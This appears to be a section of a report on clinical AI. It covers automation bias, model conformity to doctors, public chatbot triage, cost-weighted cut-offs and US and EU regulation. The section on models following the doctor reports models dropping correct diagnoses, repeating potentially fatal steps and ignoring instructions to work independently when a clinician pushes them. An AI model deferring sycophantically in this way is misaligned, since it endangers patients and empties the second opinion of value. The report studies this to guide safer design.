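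Showing the model's sources does not reliably stop doctors from accepting its wrong answers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to think its source supports it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

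Warnings about specific answers look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Some of the 72 doctors also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error, and they probably detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

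### When the model follows the doctor

A doctor's opinion can shift a model's diagnosis, just as relatives' remarks sometimes shifted ChatGPT Health's triage advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed the case alone. It then received the same case with an expert's possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway. The share of simulations in which the model and the expert had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

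The expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so following it helped. The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain probably came from copying the list.

A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first. The doctor in the earlier example, working alone, would tell 830 of the 1,000 patients that they are not having a heart attack and would be wrong about 20 of them (2.4%). An independent model would disagree with the doctor about 18 of those 20, giving the doctor a chance to reconsider. Among the 650 patients where the model agreed, only 2 would be having a heart attack (0.3%), so its agreement would be good evidence that a patient was not having one.

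If the model repeats the doctor's opinion in half of all cases, it disagrees about only 9 of the 20, and the risk among patients whom both would send home is 1.5%. If it always repeated the doctor, the risk would stay at 2.4%, and the doctor would learn nothing from asking but might still feel reassured. Of the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who gave their opinion before the model did, 97% agreed that seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

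Lopez and colleagues also gave the models misleading reasoning, like that of an inexperienced doctor, which left the right diagnosis off its list of possible diagnoses. On average, the models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, some of which expert raters thought could lead to death. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, and GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 26%.

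In another experiment, the simulated doctor disputed the model's diagnosis. When the model was right and the doctor argued for a plausible but wrong alternative, GPT-4o accepted it 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the doctor argued for the right diagnosis, they accepted it in only 26% to 28% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a right diagnosis more often when the doctor gave no reasons (73.9%) than when the doctor gave some (42.9%). It may have treated the unexplained claim as expert judgement, though the experiment can't confirm this.

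Misleading reasoning from the doctor did less damage when the input began with an admission of uncertainty, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". With this change, all three models tested recovered the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert advice, but GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps. Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

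### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients usually know less than doctors about which symptoms matter and which answers to doubt. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

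When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and named a relevant condition more often.

The conversations lost information at two points. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. Only about a third of the conditions the chatbot mentioned were relevant, and people then often failed to pick out a relevant one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages,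 but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. People using a cautious model may therefore still miss many emergencies, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

The three chatbots are now old, and the participants were role-playing. Someone with a real headache may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models could do better by asking more questions, although *CARE-Bench* found that models from 2026 still often gave advice before they had enough information.

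Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users got better results than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted how people would do in the same scenario. Many newer benchmarks rely on simulated patients, so they may overstate how well real patients would do with the same models.

### Human review as a safeguard

Hospitals and developers often count on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, and there is some evidence that they can. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors usually kept their right answers when the system was wrong. They corrected 110 answers with its help and changed 23 from right to wrong. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians could ignore the tool, and independent reviewers found no sign that it had harmed patients.

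But reviewers can also disregard good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts. The experts rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

Models have repeatedly outscored the doctors they assist on written cases, but this is weak evidence for removing the doctor, because in a written case someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a man with chest pain is grey and sweating, but the model won't have that information unless someone types it in.

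It also matters which of the model's answers the doctor reviews. In the earlier example, suppose the doctor checks only the patients whom the model would admit, and judges them independently. The doctor cancels most of the needless admissions, leaving 18, but also sends home 18 people with heart attacks, which raises the total missed to 28. If the doctor instead checks only the patients whom the model would send home, the two together miss just 2 heart attacks but admit 252 people needlessly. If a missed heart attack counts 20 times as much as a needless admission, the total loss is 578 under the first policy and 292 under the second. A hospital that has doctors approve every admission but lets the model discharge patients unchecked has chosen, perhaps unintentionally, the policy that misses more emergencies.

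### Who should answer first

One way to limit automation bias is to hide the model's answer until the doctor has committed to their own. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse and found no significant difference in overall scores. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

That seems to count against hiding the model's answer until doctors have given theirs, but the two groups differed in more than the order. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model's analysis drifted toward those answers despite instructions to work independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the model did. The doctor-first group may have done worse because its second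 opinion was less independent.

Software can keep the doctor and the model from influencing each other's first answer by running the model on the case alone, storing its answer and revealing it only after the doctor has entered one. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before giving it the doctor's reasoning, at least for models that tend to conform. The dermatology and kidney studies both recorded the doctor's answer before showing the model's, and doctors improved in both, but neither tested showing the model's answer from the start. A doctor who has committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, which could help explain why doctors in the kidney study left half of the correctable errors uncorrected after seeing a correct suggestion.

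AI Consult takes less of the doctor's time because it interrupts only when it detects a problem, but clinicians may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If the tool misses a heart attack, the doctor sees no alert and so has no wrong answer to question.

A hospital choosing between these designs would need to count the misses and false alarms that doctor and model make together, keeping the two kinds of error separate. It would learn little from ordinary cases about how doctors respond to bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, a doctor who was right faced a wrong answer in only 48 of 736 decisions. The hospital could add written cases that it knows the model gets wrong, including missed emergencies and false alarms, and record each doctor's answer before and after the doctor sees the model's. It could then combine how often doctors accepted each kind of error with the model's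 usual error rates, as in the chest pain example, to estimate how many emergencies doctor and model would miss together.

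## Putting a chosen trade-off into use

A hospital that has chosen a cost ratio still has to convert it into a probability cut-off for its model. For a ratio of 5:1, the threshold formula gives 16.7%, but that figure is right only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and most models in the emergency triage study were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest using local cases to find the cut-off that works best for a particular model.

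### Fixing a cut-off from reviewed cases

The hospital first states its ratio. Clinicians then review a sample of past cases and decide which patients needed emergency care. The model separately outputs a probability that each patient needed it. The hospital tries every possible cut-off on those probabilities and keeps the one with the lowest total error, weighted by the ratio.

The table does this for 20 invented patients at 5:1. Each row gives the result of referring that patient and everyone above.

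| Model's stated risk | Emergency? | Missed | Needless referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | Yes | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 35% | No | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| 25% | Yes | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| 20% | No | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 15% | Yes | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 14% | No | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 13% | No | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| 12% | Yes | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 11% | No | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 10% | Yes | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 9% | No | 1 | 6 | 11 |
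| 8% | No | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 7% | No | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 6% | No | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| 5% | No | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 4% | No | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 3% | Yes | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 2% | No | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1% | No | 0 | 13 | 13 |

At the textbook cut-off of 16.7%, the hospital would refer the top five patients and miss four of the seven emergencies, for a weighted error total of 22. The best cut-off, 10%, would miss one emergency and reduce the total to 10. The textbook cut-off does badly because this model understates risk. Its estimates average 16%, but 35% of the patients had an emergency. For a model that overstated risk, the best cut-off would be above 16.7%.

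By the formula, a threshold of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 9:1. To get the 5:1 ratio it wants, the hospital has to treat this model's numbers as if it wanted 9:1. Yamin and colleagues call 9:1 the model's "best fixed utility ratio", which will differ between models.

The reviewed patients also have to resemble the people the tool will see. Reviewers may want to add extra emergencies, because an ordinary caseload contains few. Suppose they did so here, and only 12% of real callers have an emergency. Each of the 13 patients without one then stands for four real callers, so every needless referral in the table should count four times. With this correction, the best cut-off becomes 15%, and the model's estimates are about right on average. A hospital that skipped the correction and kept the 10% cut-off would make two and a half times as many needless referrals.

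### Checking the cut-off on fresh cases

A cut-off nearly always looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, because it partly fits chance features of those cases. In the table, a cut-off of 3% has a penalty of only 11, and it would have been the best choice if the patient with a stated risk of 5% had turned out to have an emergency. The hospital therefore needs to test its cut-off on a second set of cases that it didn't use to choose it, a step that Yamin and colleagues do not describe.

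That set has to be large. A model that misses one of seven emergencies could have a true miss rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%. Even if it caught all of 60 new emergencies, its true miss rate could be about 5%. A service where 8% of callers have an emergency would need about 750 callers to find those 60.

A hospital can collect these cases through *shadow deployment*, in which the tool runs on current patients' data but nobody acts on its output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this option in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The hospital should obtain the probabilities in the same way throughout. If it averaged five replies per patient when it chose the cut-off, it has to average five in use, because single replies vary more.

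### An instruction, an external cut-off or further training

The simplest way to apply the choice is to write the ratio into the prompt. An instruction can influence everything the model writes, including its questions and its explanation to the patient, and a clinic can change it in a minute. But the model may not follow the instruction, especially if the model is small and has its reasoning turned off, and rewording the instruction can change the response. A hospital that uses this method should try several ratios on its reviewed cases and keep the instruction that gives the lowest total of weighted errors, even if the ratio in it isn't 5.

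With an external cut-off, the model supplies a probability and ordinary software makes the decision. In the example, the software refers everyone with a stated risk of 10% or more, whatever the model would have advised. This compensates for miscalibration as long as the model still ranks patients well. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a similar division of labour in UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the decisions.

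When software applies a cut-off to the model's stated probability, it discards any information that affects the model's own decisions but not that probability, as in the earlier diagnosis tasks. The software's decision can also conflict with the model's answer. For example, a chatbot might tell a man he probably has heartburn while the software tells him to go to hospital. The software can avoid this by deciding on the advice first and then having the model explain it.

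Further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the model's parameters. Yamin and colleagues list it as an option but did not test it in their triage study. Their follow-up study supports training a model to apply whatever ratio the prompt states, though unfamiliar wording can still cause errors. Training a model to use one fixed ratio would be cruder, because the hospital would have to retrain it to change the ratio, and nobody could tell from the prompt which ratio it had learned.

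An external cut-off is probably the best of these methods for a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to send someone to hospital, because it is the only one a hospital can enforce exactly. An instruction suits open conversation better, because no single probability covers all the advice.

### When the model or the patients change

None of the methods is permanent. The table shows what can go wrong with each one after a change.

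| Change | Instruction in the prompt | External cut-off | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model may follow the same sentence more or less closely | A stated 10% may now mean a different actual risk | Someone has to repeat the training on the new model |
| Different reasoning level | The model may stop following the ratio | Stated probabilities may shift | Skills learned at one level may not carry over |
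| Different patients | The ratio still holds, but the risk estimates may be wrong | The same stated risk may go with more or fewer emergencies | The model may keep the habits that suited the old patients |

Even switching to a better model can change the trade-off. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model in the example with a well-calibrated one, the old cut-off of 10% applies a ratio of 9:1 instead of 5:1, and the new model sends in more people needlessly until someone readjusts the cut-off.

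The hospital can rerun its reviewed cases after every update. Because a supplier may change a model without announcing it, Innolitics proposes nightly reruns. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, lists three forms of monitoring that FDA is considering: repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

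A fixed set of old cases can reveal a change in the model but not in the patients, so the hospital also has to sample new cases. Needless referrals are easy to count because those patients arrive at the hospital, whereas missed emergencies are among the patients sent home. If 1% of the patients sent home have an emergency, a random review of 50 of their records will find none about 60% of the time, even if every record shows what happened to the patient. Reviewing more of the patients just below the cut-off should find misses faster, though it will overlook emergencies that the model rated as very low risk.

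### Labels for a model's values

A buyer could skip some of this work if makers published how their tools weigh errors. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a "Model Facts" label for medical AI, which would tell clinicians when to use a model's output and when not to. In 2026, *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* proposed another label, called Values In the Model. Isaac Kohane led that work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

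Testers would run each tool on a library of cases in which values conflict, such as whether to feed a patient with anorexia against her will, and compare its choices with those of clinicians, patients, insurers and other groups. The label would show which group's choices were closest to the tool's and whether the tool favored intervention or restraint. It would also list any deliberate tuning, for example toward more procedures in a hospital that earns a fee for each one.

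This would help a buyer notice an insurer's priorities in a tool meant for patients. But a single label for each model could mislead, because a model's advice can change with the role it is given, as in the growth hormone case, or with its reasoning level. MIT EECS's *3 Questions* makes a related point about tasks. Checking a model for drafting billing codes from clinical notes gives a developer little evidence about whether it should decide who sees a specialist.

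A label would be more useful if it described one configuration used for one task. For a triage tool, it could give the model version, reasoning level and cut-off, along with the share of emergencies missed, the false-alarm rate and the implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm on a named set of cases. A hospital can't tell from the phrase "leans toward intervention" whether the tool treats a missed emergency as 5 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

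### What the rules require

US law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four criteria, explained in the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's judgement without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

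Software that advises patients therefore counts as a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few standard measurements, but it does intend to oversee one that predicts heart problems within 24 hours, which is close to what a triage tool does for the man with chest pain.

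FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk device software, so these products can be sold without FDA review. McDermott Will & Schulte concludes in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that FDA's January changes allow more products onto the market without such a review.

In nonbinding guidance, FDA recommends that exempt software come with a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Those results might include sensitivity and specificity, but FDA does not ask for an operating point or the weight given to each error.

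The August discussion paper comes closer to the issue. In it, FDA suggests that a tool for deciding how urgently someone needs care could cause harm by recommending too much care as well as too little. Innolitics reports that benchmark tests would cover both errors. However, FDA presents the paper only as a request for comments, and it creates no duties. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

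The EU's AI Act sets requirements for makers of "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI-enabled medical devices remain in this group after a political agreement in May 2026. The device industry had asked to meet these requirements through existing device law instead, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

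The duties have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes emergency patient triage, so some triage tools may face the earlier date. The duties could also become lighter because the amended Act lets the European Commission limit a requirement where device law already gives equal protection.

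According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, one transparency duty was not postponed, and makers of systems that interact directly with people must still make clear that the user is dealing with an AI. This disclosure does not cover how the system weighs errors.

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, makers will have to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A maker could report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, which together give the operating point, but the Act does not prescribe those metrics. Neither the Act nor FDA's guidance requires a maker to disclose the relative weight it gives to missed diagnoses and false alarms.

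### Who answers for a harmful default

Many medical tools run on a model that another company built. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate it. A company that sells a triage tool therefore can't answer a regulator's questions by citing tests of the underlying model. FDA has also asked how device makers should detect changes to a model they don't control, whether through contracts or technical checks.

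Responsibility after sale is less clear. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is seeking views on how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Each country's liability law separately determines whether an injured patient can claim compensation, and from whom.

Whoever can change the trade-off should have to justify it. If a company fixes the prompt and the cut-off, it has chosen the default trade-off, even if it never considered a ratio. A hospital that sets its own cut-off takes on that part of the responsibility and should record who approved the ratio and on what evidence. It can also require its supplier to give notice of updates and to keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one.

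### Whether consumer tools should need approval before sale

The case for requiring approval before sale is strongest for consumer triage tools, because no clinician reviews the advice before it reaches the patient. The FDA is considering whether this makes tools for patients riskier. The public can also start using a tool before independent test results are available, as happened with ChatGPT Health. A review before sale could require the company to state acceptable rates for both kinds of error in advance and show that its product met them.

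Innolitics argues against relying on large studies before sale. Such a study covers one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers, so it has an interest in this view, but its objection that a study covers only one version is sound. Strict rules might also push people toward general chatbots that their makers do not present as medical products. Covington notes that the discussion paper leaves open which functions count as devices.

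The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. For a consumer triage tool, that exchange works better for false positives than for false negatives. False negatives do more harm, but they are harder to monitor because a company may never learn what happened to a user its tool told to stay at home.

A reasonable compromise would be a short test before sale, on cases the company has not seen, with separate limits for missed emergencies and false alarms. The company would repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or reasoning level changed. This could fit within FDA's existing *predetermined change control plan*, in which a maker describes certain future changes in advance and can then make them without a new application. A plan for a triage tool could set out how the company will refit its cut-off after an update and at what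 miss rate it would have to withdraw the new version.
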